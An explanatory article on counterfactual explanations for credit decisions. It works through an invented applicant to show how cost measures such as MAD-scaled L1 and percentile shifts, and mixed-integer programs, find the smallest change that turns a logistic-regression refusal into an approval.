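# Counterfactual explanations of credit decisions: finding the smallest change that flips a linear or logistic score by mixed-integer programming

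## What is a counterfactual explanation of a credit decision?

A counterfactual explanation of a credit decision states how an applicant's data would have to differ for the lender's model to decide otherwise. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who is refused a loan and told that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. The applicant learns one fact that stood in the way and the value it would have needed, but nothing about how the model works internally.

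Many such statements are true of any one refusal. If £45,000 would have been enough, then in most models £60,000 would have been too, and so perhaps would a smaller loan or a longer credit history. The useful statements describe small changes, so finding one means searching for the smallest change that turns the refusal into an approval. With complicated models, the search may return only an approximate answer. When the model adds up the applicant's data with fixed weights, a solver can find the smallest change exactly. Regulated retail lenders still rely heavily on such models.

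### The score and the cut-off

The data about an applicant come as a list of features, such as income or the number of credit cards. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the intercept. The result is the score:

score(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x is the applicant's list of d features, the w's are the weights and b is the intercept. Logistic regression adds one step, which turns the score into a probability of the good outcome, repayment:

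P = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The weights come from past loans. A fitting procedure picks the values under which the repayments and defaults that the lender actually saw are most probable. (Some lenders model the probability of default instead, which only reverses the signs.)

Logistic regression became the industry's default by the 1990s and remains so in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026). Lenders and regulators value it because each weight corresponds to a risk factor that an auditor can inspect, even though other methods are more accurate. The paper cites a benchmark of 41 classifiers in which methods that combine many models beat it by 3 to 5 points of AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks good borrowers above bad ones. In practice the model often takes the form of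 a scorecard, a weighted sum that divides each feature into ranges and gives points for each range. A sample scorecard in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) gives 8 points to an applicant who has never been 30 to 59 days late with a payment, and deducts 13 points from one who has been late once and 29 from one who has been late twice or more.

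This example uses an invented applicant and an invented lender whose model has an intercept of 1.5 and five features. Card utilisation is the percentage of the applicant's card limits in use. Inquiries are recent requests by lenders to see the applicant's credit file.

| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | – | – | 1.5 |
| Annual income, in $1,000 | 0.04 | 40 | 1.6 |
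| Card utilisation, in points | −0.03 | 80 | −2.4 |
| Recent inquiries | −0.4 | 3 | −1.2 |
| Savings account (1 = yes) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Age, in years | 0.02 | 30 | 0.6 |
| **Score** | | | **0.1** |

A score of 0.1 gives P = 0.525, so by the model's estimate this applicant is slightly more likely than not to repay. The lender requires a probability of at least 0.8, so it refuses the application.

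The logistic formula is a curve, which looks like trouble for anyone who wants to use a solver that accepts only linear conditions. A little algebra removes it. Dividing P by 1 − P gives the odds of repayment, and the formula makes these odds equal to e^score. Taking logarithms,

score = ln( P / (1 − P) )

so the score of a logistic model is the log-odds of the good outcome. Because the right-hand side always rises when P rises, a condition on the probability is the same thing as a condition on the score. For any required probability τ,

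P ≥ τ exactly when score ≥ ln( τ / (1 − τ) )

This equivalence is exact, and Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) use it in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* to compute the effort that refused mortgage applicants would need to reach approval. The number on the equivalence's right-hand side is the cut-off, the lowest score at which the lender approves. For τ = 0.8 the cut-off is ln 4, or 1.386, so the invented applicant's gap, the cut-off minus the present score, is 1.286. The applicant's odds are about 1.1 to 1 and need to be 4 to 1.

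If the applicant's features change by a₁, a₂ and so on, the score changes by w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, and the lender approves if that sum is at least as large as the gap. This condition is linear in the changes, so a method built for linear models also works for logistic regression. The same reasoning is awkward on the probability scale, because equal changes in score can produce different changes in probability. Under this model, opening a savings account adds 0.5 to anybody's score, but it raises the invented applicant's probability from 0.525 to 0.646 and that of someone with a score of 3 only from 0.953 to 0.971.

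The cut-off is a business choice, not part of the fitted model. Fang and colleagues mention that lenders usually base it on target approval rates and tolerance for risk. A lender that charged more interest might accept a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to a score of zero, and would then approve the invented applicant without any change. A counterfactual explanation explains the decision, which depends on both the score and the cut-off.

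### Why the weights are not enough

Anyone at the lender can read the weights of a linear model and list the features that lowered a refused applicant's score most, but the applicant may need more than this list. For the invented applicant, the list would be card utilisation, at −2.4, followed by inquiries, at −1.2.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, object that such a list does not tell an applicant whose income and loan amount mattered most whether changing one of them would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even both would fall short. The invented applicant has the same problem. If utilisation can fall by at most 30 points, the score rises by at most 0.9, which does not close the gap. Clearing all three inquiries adds 1.2, which is also too little, though it raises the score more than the change in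 utilisation does, even though utilisation is at the top of the list. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not fault the methods that rank features by importance, because those methods were designed to explain a model's predictions rather than what happens at a cut-off.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) makes the related point that a transparent model does not necessarily protect applicants. A lender can publish every weight of a linear model and still leave some people with no way to obtain approval, for instance because the model relies on age or because the cut-off is strict. Even with the weights published, someone has to search separately for each applicant to find which changes, if any, would lead to approval.

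### From web pages to loans

The idea began outside credit. Martens and Provost's 2011 working paper, *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, sought to explain why software had put a text into a certain category. The version published in *MIS Quarterly* in 2014, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, has a case study about advertisers who did not want their ads on pages with adult content or hate speech. A model for this task may have a weight for each of a million words, so a manager can learn very little about one blocked page from a table of weights. The 2014 paper defines an explanation as a set of words such that removing all of them changes the category, while removing only some of them does not. One page was classified as adult because of six words, including "welcome", which seemed out of place until Martens and Provost recalled that adult sites often greet visitors with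 a notice asking them to confirm their age.

Martens and Provost expressly left credit scoring aside because credit regulators often wanted every possible decision to be justifiable before a model went into use, and accepted only linear models with a few intuitive variables. Explaining decisions one at a time therefore seemed not to meet the regulators' need. This argument has weight when the explanation is for a regulator, but is much weaker when it is for a refused applicant, who has one decision to deal with.

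Wachter and colleagues extended the idea to decisions about people and to features of every kind. They thought the earlier method was too specific to documents because it could only remove words, and an income can't be removed the way a word can. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, including Provost, call this a misreading. They say the definition always covered any set of inputs that jointly drives a decision, and that "removing" a feature can mean replacing it with a typical value.

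The general logic carries over to loans, but the two definitions differ. Martens and Provost call an explanation minimal if no part of it would flip the decision alone. The invented applicant could cut utilisation by 30 points and open a savings account, or clear all three inquiries and earn $5,000 more. Each pair of changes adds 1.4 to the score, but no single change in either pair closes the gap, so both pairs are minimal in this sense and the definition gives no way to choose between them. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change. They borrow the notion of the "closest possible world" from the philosopher David Lewis, who used nearness between possible worlds in 1973 to say when an "if … would" sentence is true. Closeness requires a measure of distance, which makes it possible to rank the two pairs.

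Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) explain in *From What Ifs to Insights* that a counterfactual explanation starts with a given outcome, and the counterfactual is the set of inputs that would have produced it. In causal inference, the researcher instead picks a treatment, and the counterfactual is the outcome that would have followed. A counterfactual explanation is causal only in the sense that different inputs would have caused the lender's system to decide differently. It does not show whether the change would make anyone more likely to repay.

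### Three aims that pull apart

Wachter and colleagues, who had European data protection law in mind, proposed that an explanation should help a person understand why a decision was made, find grounds to contest it, and see what would have to change to get a better result under the current model. They argued that counterfactual explanations help with all three.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that one counterfactual cannot help a person both contest a decision and change the next one, because the two purposes involve features that hardly overlap. Someone who contests a refusal assumes that something went wrong, and the informative counterfactuals are about features that ought not to matter, such as race, gender or age. Someone who wants a loan next year takes the model as given and needs to hear about features that a person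 can change.

In the invented model, the applicant would score 1.4 and get the loan at age 95, with everything else unchanged. This is worthless as advice but has some value as evidence, because it suggests that age contributed little to the rejection. Another applicant, with a score of 1.3, would have got the loan if they had been five years older, and might well want to know that.

Wachter and colleagues also envisaged applicants contesting a decision by using the explanation to check the lender's data. If the explanation cites three credit inquiries and the applicant remembers only one, the applicant can dispute the record, so here a changeable feature does help. Huang and Grote doubt that this works well as a general method, because counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect data errors. The explanation mentions only some features, and the error may be in another.

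A counterfactual explanation also helps people understand a decision less than it seems to. Ustun and colleagues say that the actions they compute do not reflect the principal reasons for a prediction. The invented applicant could win approval by earning $20,000 more and opening a savings account, which adds 1.3 to the score. An applicant told only this would not learn that card utilisation had lowered the score more than anything else. A search limited to what people can change is designed for the third aim and serves the first two less fully.

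### The general problem

Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals by starting from random values and adjusting them step by step towards the wanted score while staying close to the person's real data. On a set of law-school records in which race was coded as 0 or 1, this search returned race values of −0.65 and 2.02. They fixed this by running the search once with race held at 0 and once with it held at 1, then keeping the closer result. This method needs only two runs for one yes-or-no feature, but more than a million for twenty.

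Two papers at the same conference in Atlanta in January 2019 addressed this with integer programming, a family of methods for optimising when some quantities must be whole numbers. One was by Ustun and colleagues. The other was *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* by Russell (2019), who had co-written the 2017 paper and now concentrated on financial decisions and on features that mix numbers with special codes. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) lists an earlier integer program, from 2015, that did a similar job for models made of decision trees.

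Russell kept to the 2017 definition and looked for the nearest data point x′ that gets the wanted decision. Ustun and colleagues started from the person. They define recourse as the ability of a person to obtain the wanted decision from a fixed model, by altering inputs that the person is able to alter. Their version of the problem is the more useful one for credit, and it reads:

minimise cost(a; x)

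subject to f(x + a) = approve, and a ∈ A(x)

In this formula, x is the applicant's present data and f is the lender's rule, which approves or refuses. The unknown a is the action, a list of changes with one entry for each feature and zeros for the features that stay the same. The cost function measures how large or how hard an action is. Ustun and colleagues require only that it assign zero to no change and never assign a larger change a lower value than a smaller one. Russell's distance, which gives each change its own weight, is one possible cost function.

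The action set A(x) contains every action that the modeller permits for this applicant. It excludes changes that make no sense, such as going from five credit cards to half a card. It also depends on the applicant's current features. For example, it may allow an applicant to gain a doctorate but not to lose one. A feature that no permitted action changes is immutable, and age is the usual example. The modeller sets these limits by judgement, and the quality of the explanation depends on how sound that judgement is.

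For a linear or logistic model, the condition f(x + a) = approve becomes the inequality derived above, that the weighted changes must add up to at least the gap. (Ustun and colleagues use a cut-off of zero, which is equivalent to subtracting the original cut-off from the intercept.) The solver either returns a permitted action that flips the decision at the lowest cost or proves that no permitted action flips it. Both results hold only for the given model and action set. Karimi and colleagues distinguish between asking what profile would have led to the loan and asking what the applicant could do to reach that profile. The formula answers the first question directly, but it answers the second only if people can change each feature without affecting the others.

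The invented applicant has this action set:

| Feature | Permitted changes | Most it can add to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | up by $5,000, $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000 | 0.8 |
| Card utilisation | down by 10, 20 or 30 points | 0.9 |
| Recent inquiries | down by 1, 2 or 3 | 1.2 |
| Savings account | open one | 0.5 |
| Age | none | 0 |

Counting "no change" as an option, the applicant has five choices for income, four for utilisation, four for inquiries and two for the savings account, which makes 160 possible actions. The largest changes together would add 3.4 to the score, far more than the 1.286 the applicant needs, but changing only one feature is never enough. Of the 160 actions, 118 flip the decision, ranging from modest changes to two features to the largest change to every feature. One of them is to cut utilisation by 30 points and shed one inquiry, and another is to earn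 $20,000 more and open a savings account. Both add exactly 1.3 to the score, so the choice between them depends entirely on the cost function.

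## How is the size of a change measured?

The simplest measure is Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature. On raw data, the result depends on the units. The invented lender records income in thousands of dollars. With age held fixed, the nearest point at which the applicant's score reaches the cut-off has $125 more income, 0.09 points less card utilisation, 1.25 fewer inquiries and 1.56 new savings accounts. If the lender recorded income in hundreds of thousands of dollars and adjusted the weight to match, it would make the same decisions, but the nearest approved point would have $31,350 more income and almost no other change.

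Raw distance gives one unit of every feature the same weight, so if income is measured in thousands of dollars, one credit inquiry counts as much as $1,000 of income. The smallest change that leads to approval is then made to whichever features have large units.

Raw Euclidean distance caused problems in Wachter and colleagues' law-school experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict students' first-year grades from race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average, and asked what would have given each student an average prediction. In the first draft of their paper, the search returned impossible values for race and changed grade averages far more readily than exam scores. One student had an exam score of 30.5 and a grade average of 3.3. With race restricted to 0 or 1, the nearest counterfactual raised the exam score only to 31.2 but the grade average to 4.4, on a scale that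 normally stops at 4. Grades span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an impossible change in grades is a short distance. The published version, with a different group of students, has counterfactuals with grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6.

Dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation helped a good deal. The same student now needed an exam score of 33.0 and no change in grades. Race stayed at its recorded value for all four students in the draft, and only one student's grade average changed, by 0.1. However, the published formula for this scaled distance mistakenly divides the squared difference by the standard deviation instead of the standard deviation squared, so a change of units would still affect the answer.

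### Scaling by the median absolute deviation

The version that Wachter and colleagues published in 2018 also contains a measure missing from the first draft, the weighted L1 distance. It adds up the absolute changes instead of their squares, and divides each by the feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD:

d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x′₁| / MAD₁ + … + |x_d − x′_d| / MAD_d

A feature's MAD is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. If five borrowers earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $55,000 and $80,000, the median is $40,000, the distances from it are $20,000, $10,000, zero, $15,000 and $40,000, and the MAD is $15,000. If the highest earner made $300,000 instead, the MAD would still be $15,000, but the standard deviation would rise from about $21,000 to $106,000. A $10,000 raise, measured in standard deviations, would then be only a fifth as large as before. The MAD's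 resistance to outliers is a good reason to use it for credit data, where a few people have very large incomes or debts.

The scale comes from the lender's data. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) points out that someone who can only submit applications and see the decisions therefore cannot calculate it.

Yes-or-no features break the formula. If most borrowers have no savings account, the median is 0, most people's distance from it is also 0, and the MAD is therefore zero. Opening an account would then have an infinite cost. If exactly half of the borrowers have an account, the median itself is ill-defined. (A count can fail in the same way: when more than half of borrowers have never paid late, the MAD of late payments is zero too.)

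Russell avoids this problem by using the standard deviation for yes-or-no features, multiplied by a constant that makes it comparable to the MAD. For normally distributed data, the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations, so the constant should be Φ⁻¹(3/4) ≈ 0.6745, the value that three quarters of a standard normal distribution lies below. Russell's paper has the right expression but equates it with 1.48, which is the reciprocal, used to convert a MAD into a standard deviation.

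The misprint can reverse the ranking of two options. If half of the invented lender's borrowers have savings accounts, the standard deviation is 0.5 and opening an account has a size of 1 / (0.6745 × 0.5) = 2.97. With the misprinted 1.48 in place of 0.6745, the size would be 1.35. Suppose the MADs are 15 for income in thousands of dollars, 25 for utilisation and 1 for inquiries, and two pairs of changes each add 1.4 to the applicant's score. Clearing three inquiries and earning $5,000 more has a total size of 3.33. Cutting utilisation by 30 points and opening a savings account has a total size of 4.17 with 0.6745 but 2.55 with 1.48, so the misprint would make the second pair appear smaller than the first.

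Even with the right constant, scaling by spread makes changes to rare categories count as large. In the law-school data, only 6% of students identified as black. A feature that 6% of people share has a standard deviation of 0.24, so changing it adds 6.2 to the distance, about twice as much as opening the savings account. Russell noticed this effect in the earlier results, where counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged although the model used it, and only those for black students revealed the bias. With a slightly less biased model, the closest counterfactuals might not have changed race for anyone. This doesn't hurt an applicant who wants advice, but someone using these explanations to look for discrimination could miss it.

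### Why L1 changes few features

The invented applicant's costs now look like this:

| Feature | Scale | Cost of one unit | Score gained per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income, in $1,000 | 15 | 0.067 | 0.60 |
| Card utilisation, in points | 25 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Recent inquiries | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Savings account | 0.337 | 2.97 | 0.17 |

The last column is the model's weight, ignoring its sign, times the scale. Under the weighted L1 distance these rates never change: the fortieth point of utilisation costs the same as the first. If nothing limits the changes, the cheapest plan is to put everything into the feature with the best rate. Euclidean distance squares each change, so the first small step in any feature is almost free and every further step costs more than the one before. The cheapest plan then takes a little from everywhere. Here are the two solutions, with the same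 scales and no limits except that age cannot change:

| | Scaled Euclidean | Weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +$10,400 | no change |
| Card utilisation | −21.7 points | −42.9 points |
| Inquiries | −0.46 | no change |
| Savings account | +0.07 | no change |
| Size by scaled Euclidean distance | 1.22 | 1.72 |
| Size by weighted L1 distance | 2.22 | 1.72 |

Both solutions raise the score by exactly the gap. An applicant could understand the L1 advice, which is to reduce card utilisation from 80% to 37.1%. The Euclidean advice changes four features at once, and two of the changes are impossible because they would remove half an inquiry and open 7% of an account. Scaling alone does not restrict such features to whole numbers.

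Wachter and colleagues saw the same tendency in their data. Under the weighted L1 distance, none of the explanations for the five students changed the grade average. Three changed only the exam score, and the other two, for black students, also changed the student's race to white.

The L1 distance also suits the solver, because a few linear inequalities can replace the absolute values. It tends to produce short lists of changes, but this tendency has limits. The applicant's action set allows utilisation to fall by only 30 points, so at least one other feature has to change. The L1 distance also doesn't count how many features change, so a plan with three small changes can have a smaller L1 distance than a plan with one large change. When Russell listed alternative explanations for home-equity credit applicants in order of distance, the number of features in each explanation rose and fell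 along the list.

The two plans each add 1.3 to the applicant's score, but they differ in size under this measure. Cutting utilisation by 30 points and having one fewer inquiry is a change of 2.20, while earning $20,000 more and opening a savings account is a change of 4.30, so the first plan is the smaller change.

### Percentile costs

Ustun and colleagues measure a change to a feature by how far it moves a person's percentile in the population. Let Q_j(v) be the share of people whose value for feature j is v or lower. A raise that takes someone from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income increases Q_j by 0.05, regardless of the currency or how much the richest person earns. They propose two cost functions based on Q_j.

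The maximum percentile shift is the largest change of rank in any one feature:

cost(a; x) = max over j of | Q_j(x_j + a_j) − Q_j(x_j) |

The maximum percentile shift is easy to interpret. If its smallest value for a person is 0.25, every permitted action that wins approval moves at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. Ustun and colleagues recommend it for auditing a model. An auditor can allow very large changes, solve the problem once for each refused person, and then count how many people would need a shift of more than 50 percentiles, or more than 90, without running a new audit for each limit. The measure is cruder as advice for one applicant, because it counts only the largest shift. An action that moves one feature by 25 percentiles scores the same as an action that moves five features by 25 percentiles each.

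For advice, they propose the total log-percentile shift. It looks at the share of people who rank above the applicant, 1 − Q, and at the ratio by which that share changes. The printed formula is the sum over the features of

log( (1 − Q_j(x_j + a_j)) / (1 − Q_j(x_j)) )

When a feature increases, this ratio is smaller than 1 and its logarithm is negative. The formula as printed therefore gives a bigger improvement a lower cost, which violates the paper's own condition that larger actions must not have lower costs. Taking the absolute value of each term fixes this. Going from the 90th to the 95th percentile then has a cost of |ln(0.05/0.10)| = 0.693, and going from the 50th to the 55th has a cost of |ln(0.45/0.50)| = 0.105. Both changes are five percentiles, but the first has more than six times the cost because it halves the number of people ahead. Going from the 50th to the 75th percentile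 also halves that number, so it has the same cost as going from the 90th to the 95th.

The formula assumes that improvement gets harder near the top, which is plausible for income. For a feature where lower is better, it treats the last reductions as the easiest unless the modeller reverses the scale first. Without that reversal, lowering card utilisation from the 95th percentile to the 90th has a size of 0.693, while lowering it from the 10th to the 5th has a size of only 0.054.

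Simpler percentile costs avoid the sign problem. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) uses both the maximum and the sum of the absolute percentile shifts as measures of difficulty.

### Does the cost measure effort?

These numbers are at best rough measures of difficulty. The MAD and the percentile both describe how people differ from one another at one moment, which may have little to do with how hard it is for one person to change. Incomes vary widely because people have different occupations and have worked for different lengths of time, and this wide spread makes a raise count as a small change. By the figures above, earning $15,000 more a year is exactly as hard as having one fewer inquiry on the credit file. Opening a savings account, which may take an afternoon, is almost three times as hard as either.

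Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that their functions treat a percentile change as equally difficult for every feature, and suggest that an expert could set the relative difficulties instead. Either way, choosing the numbers requires judgement. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that such explanations are "far more complex and subjective than they appear". A change can also have drawbacks outside the loan application. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) gives the example of a better-paid job with worse health insurance, which helps with the lender but may still be a bad move.

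*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on credit. In a pilot, 20 online workers imagined that a lender had refused them a loan and chose between two ways of getting it. One was a smaller change by plain L1 distance, with each feature divided by its range. The other was a smaller change by a weighted version of that distance, with weights that the researchers had set according to how hard each feature seemed to change. Participants chose the first in about 64% of cases and the second in about 36%. Random choice would have given 50%, so plain distance was a weak guide to their preferences and the weighted distance was worse than chance. The study is small, but it is evidence against letting an expert set the weights. The participants' reasons suggest that the weights failed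 because people disagreed about which changes were easier. One ranked a better credit score as the second-easiest of five changes, and another ranked it as the hardest. A third preferred moving from a private employer to a government job over borrowing less.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. With the three topics pooled, L1 distance and the number of changed features each had a correlation below 0.1 in size with the ratings, and the direction of the relationship varied by topic. Participants rated how understandable, plausible and satisfying the explanations were, without having to imagine making the changes themselves. The study therefore casts doubt on distance as a measure of a good explanation, but provides little evidence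 about distance as a measure of effort.

### Learning an applicant's own costs

If people differ this much, the lender could ask them. It can't simply ask for the weights, because people find it hard to state preferences as numbers, as *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) notes. Comparisons are easier. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024), people say which of two features would be easier to change, and a statistical method known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into numbers. It gives each feature f an ease β_f, such that

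P(f is easier than g) = e^(β_f) / ( e^(β_f) + e^(β_g) )

The fitting procedure finds the β's that best account for the answers, and the cost of a feature is −β_f. These numerical costs make it possible to compare combinations of changes, which a ranking alone doesn't always allow. If someone finds utilisation easiest to change, then income, then inquiries, we can't tell from this order whether changing utilisation and inquiries together is easier than changing income alone. However, the answers don't determine where zero lies, because adding the same amount to every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The choice of zero affects any comparison between a plan with two changes and a plan with one.

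Rawal and Lakkaraju tested their method only in simulation. Choudhury and colleagues tested it on people in their main study, in which 41 participants each had two interviews of about an hour. In the first, participants made 25 choices between pairs of recommendations, and the researchers used these to estimate each person's weights. In the second, participants chose between a recommendation that was closer by plain distance and one that was closer by their own weights. They picked the latter 80.2% of the time, and only two of the 41 mostly preferred plain distance. This is a large improvement over the pilot, and the measure is still a weighted L1 distance, so that form of cost function seems to work well enough once the weights are the applicant's own.

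The findings call for caution because the participants came largely through student mailing lists and personal contacts, the loan applications were imaginary, and choosing a plan in an interview is much easier than paying off a credit card. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) found in simulations that asking users a handful of questions could considerably reduce the effort needed to follow the advice. It also explains that realistic tests are scarce because a researcher would have to create a situation in which people feel that a machine has treated them unfairly in something that matters to them.

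Two hours of interviews per refused applicant is also more than a lender is likely to offer. One alternative is to work with uncertain costs. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) keeps every cost function that fits the applicant's answers so far, and looks for advice that takes the whole set into account. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, ask nothing at all. Their method draws 1,000 plausible cost functions at random, some for people who would rather change their job than their education and some for the opposite, and searches for a set S of ten options that minimises

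(1/1000) × the sum over i of ( the lowest cost of any option in S under cost function i )

For each cost function, only the best option counts, because an applicant needs only one that suits them. In simulations on census data, the method found an option that scored low enough on the user's cost function for 76% of users, compared with 50% for the method of Ustun and colleagues. On criminal-justice data, the figures were 84% and 66%.

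These results somewhat overstate the newer method's advantage. The simulated users' hidden costs came from the same distribution that the method had sampled from, although it also did well when the two distributions differed. More importantly for credit scoring, the model under test was a neural network, and Ustun and colleagues designed their program for linear models. Of the options their program produced, 79% on the census data and 44% on the other dataset were distinct and flipped the decision. With a linear model, all of them would have flipped it. In a separate test, human annotators preferred the newer method's advice in 57% of cases and the older method's in 25%, but they were judging by preferences that the researchers had given them.

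Applicants may want more say than this. In a survey of 40 people for *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (2023), 60% would rather state preferences about individual features than receive one recommendation or a list of them. The paper's method lets users score features, rank them or set bounds on how far each may change. A single preference can change the advice for the invented applicant. If they say that opening a savings account is trivial and the lender lowers its cost from 2.97 to 0.2, then opening one and cutting utilisation by 30 points costs 1.4. This plan now ranks ahead of the one that combines the same cut in utilisation with one fewer inquiry, which costs 2.2. Both plans win approval under either set of costs, because the cost function only ranks the actions and doesn't affect which ones flip the decision.

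Bounds, unlike costs, remove actions altogether. Choudhury and colleagues found that people have such limits by enlarging the changes in a participant's preferred plan step by step until the participant gave up on it. One participant ruled out any income rise above 20%, which would have required a new job, and another ruled out any credit score above 780, which would have taken years of punctual payments. Yet researchers studying personalised advice have mostly asked about costs and left out individual limits, according to *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026). A high cost is a poor substitute for a limit, because the solver will still recommend a high-cost change when it finds no lower-cost one. If the invented applicant could raise their income by at most 20%, or $8,000, the action set should leave out the raises of $10,000, $15,000 and $20,000.

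## How does a mixed-integer program find the smallest change?

Once the modeller has chosen a cost function and an action set, someone still has to find the cheapest permitted action that closes the gap. Wachter and colleagues looked for it without strictly requiring the decision to flip. Their search minimises the sum of two terms, the distance from the applicant's data and a penalty for missing the wanted output:

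d(x, x′) + λ (f(x′) − t)²

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, t is the desired output, and λ sets how heavily the difference between them counts. The search finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to t. It needs only the slope of f at each point, so it also works for neural networks.

Russell, a co-author of this objective, stopped using it for linear models two years later. When f is a linear score, the sum has only one minimum, so the search can't settle at a wrong one. However, reaching that minimum accurately is difficult, and the minimum itself is also a problem.

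### Replacing the penalty with a constraint

For any fixed λ, the best x′ falls short of the target. Suppose the invented applicant's utilisation can fall without limit. Under the weighted L1 distance, lowering utilisation raises the score by 0.75 per unit of distance, more than changing any other feature does, so only utilisation changes. Each further 0.01 of score adds 0.0133 to the distance and reduces the penalty by about 0.02 × λ × (the remaining shortfall). These amounts are equal when the shortfall is 0.667/λ, which is never zero. With λ = 10, the search returns a utilisation of 39.3%, but the lender approves only at 37.1% or below, so an applicant who followed the advice exactly would be refused again.

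A larger λ shrinks the shortfall but makes the search harder. Russell compares the shape of the objective to a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary. A small step across the valley changes the objective greatly, while a step along it, which trades one feature against another, changes it very little. A method that follows the slope therefore has to take tiny steps. The L1 distance also adds a kink wherever a feature keeps its current value, and a solution that changes few features sits on many of these kinks.

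The squared term also penalises plans that raise the score past the cut-off, and whole-number changes usually do this rather than reach it exactly. At λ = 1,000, a plan that adds 1.4 to the applicant's score when only 1.286 is needed has a penalty of 12.9, more than the distance of the largest action in the action set (8.5).

Russell's program minimises the distance subject to an explicit constraint that the score reach or pass the cut-off. It therefore needs no λ and does not penalise overshooting.

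### Continuous changes

The condition on the score is already linear, but the distance is not, because of the absolute values. The standard remedy is to split each change a_j into a rise r_j and a fall s_j, neither of which can be negative, so that a_j = r_j − s_j. The program is then:

minimise c₁(r₁ + s₁) + … + c_d(r_d + s_d)

subject to w₁(r₁ − s₁) + … + w_d(r_d − s_d) ≥ gap

and 0 ≤ r_j ≤ R_j, 0 ≤ s_j ≤ S_j for every feature j

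Here c_j is the cost of one unit of feature j, and R_j and S_j are the largest permitted rise and fall. The sum r_j + s_j equals the absolute change only if one of the two is zero. No line of the program demands this, but the minimisation brings it about. Raising income by $15,000 and lowering it by $5,000 would affect the score exactly as a raise of $10,000 does, at twice the cost. (The program printed in Russell's paper uses the absolute changes in the condition on the score as well. This must be a misprint, because it would count a pay cut as a raise.)

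This program is simple enough to solve without a solver. One can take the features in descending order of |w_j| / c_j, the score gained per unit of cost, and change each up to its limit until the score gap is closed. The last feature changed may stop short of its limit, but every other feature is either unchanged or at its limit. Tighter limits lead to longer lists of changes because each feature can close less of the gap.

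For the invented applicant, utilisation changes first. It falls by the full 30 points, which adds 0.9 to the score and 1.2 to the objective. A $9,657 raise in income then adds the remaining 0.386 needed for the score and 0.644 to the objective, bringing the objective to 1.844.

### Whole numbers and yes-or-no features

A raise of $9,657 is an odd amount to recommend, but it is possible. If inquiries had offered the second-best rate instead of income, the same method would have given a reduction of 0.97 inquiries, which is impossible. Rounding down would leave the applicant short of the cut-off, and rounding up does not always give the smallest total change.

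Ustun and colleagues avoid fractions by listing every permitted value in advance. Each changeable feature j gets a grid of possible changes a_j1, a_j2 and so on. For each of them the program has a binary variable v_jk, which equals 1 if the plan includes that change and 0 otherwise. Another binary variable, u_j, equals 1 if the feature stays as it is. Leaving out immutable features, which need no variables at all, the program is:

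minimise the sum of c_jk v_jk over all features j and changes k

subject to: the sum of w_j a_jk v_jk over all j and k ≥ gap

u_j + v_j1 + v_j2 + … = 1 for every feature j

and every u_j and v_jk is 0 or 1

The second condition makes the solver choose exactly one option per feature, counting "no change" as an option. Without it, the solver could combine the 10-point and 30-point cuts in utilisation into a 40-point cut, which is not in the action set.

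The invented applicant's program has eleven v's and four u's:

| Change | Gain in score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Income +$5,000 | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| Income +$10,000 | 0.4 | 0.667 |
| Income +$15,000 | 0.6 | 1.000 |
| Income +$20,000 | 0.8 | 1.333 |
| Utilisation −10 points | 0.3 | 0.400 |
| Utilisation −20 points | 0.6 | 0.800 |
| Utilisation −30 points | 0.9 | 1.200 |
| One fewer inquiry | 0.4 | 1.000 |
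| Two fewer inquiries | 0.8 | 2.000 |
| Three fewer inquiries | 1.2 | 3.000 |
| Open a savings account | 0.5 | 2.965 |

The modeller calculates both columns of numbers before the solver starts, so each cost enters the program as a constant multiplied by a binary variable. The costs can therefore follow any formula, including the log-percentile shift, which is not linear in the size of the change. The maximum percentile shift is not a sum, so the program gets one extra variable for the overall cost, and a condition for each feature that this variable be at least as large as the cost of the feature's chosen change. Minimising this variable minimises the largest shift.

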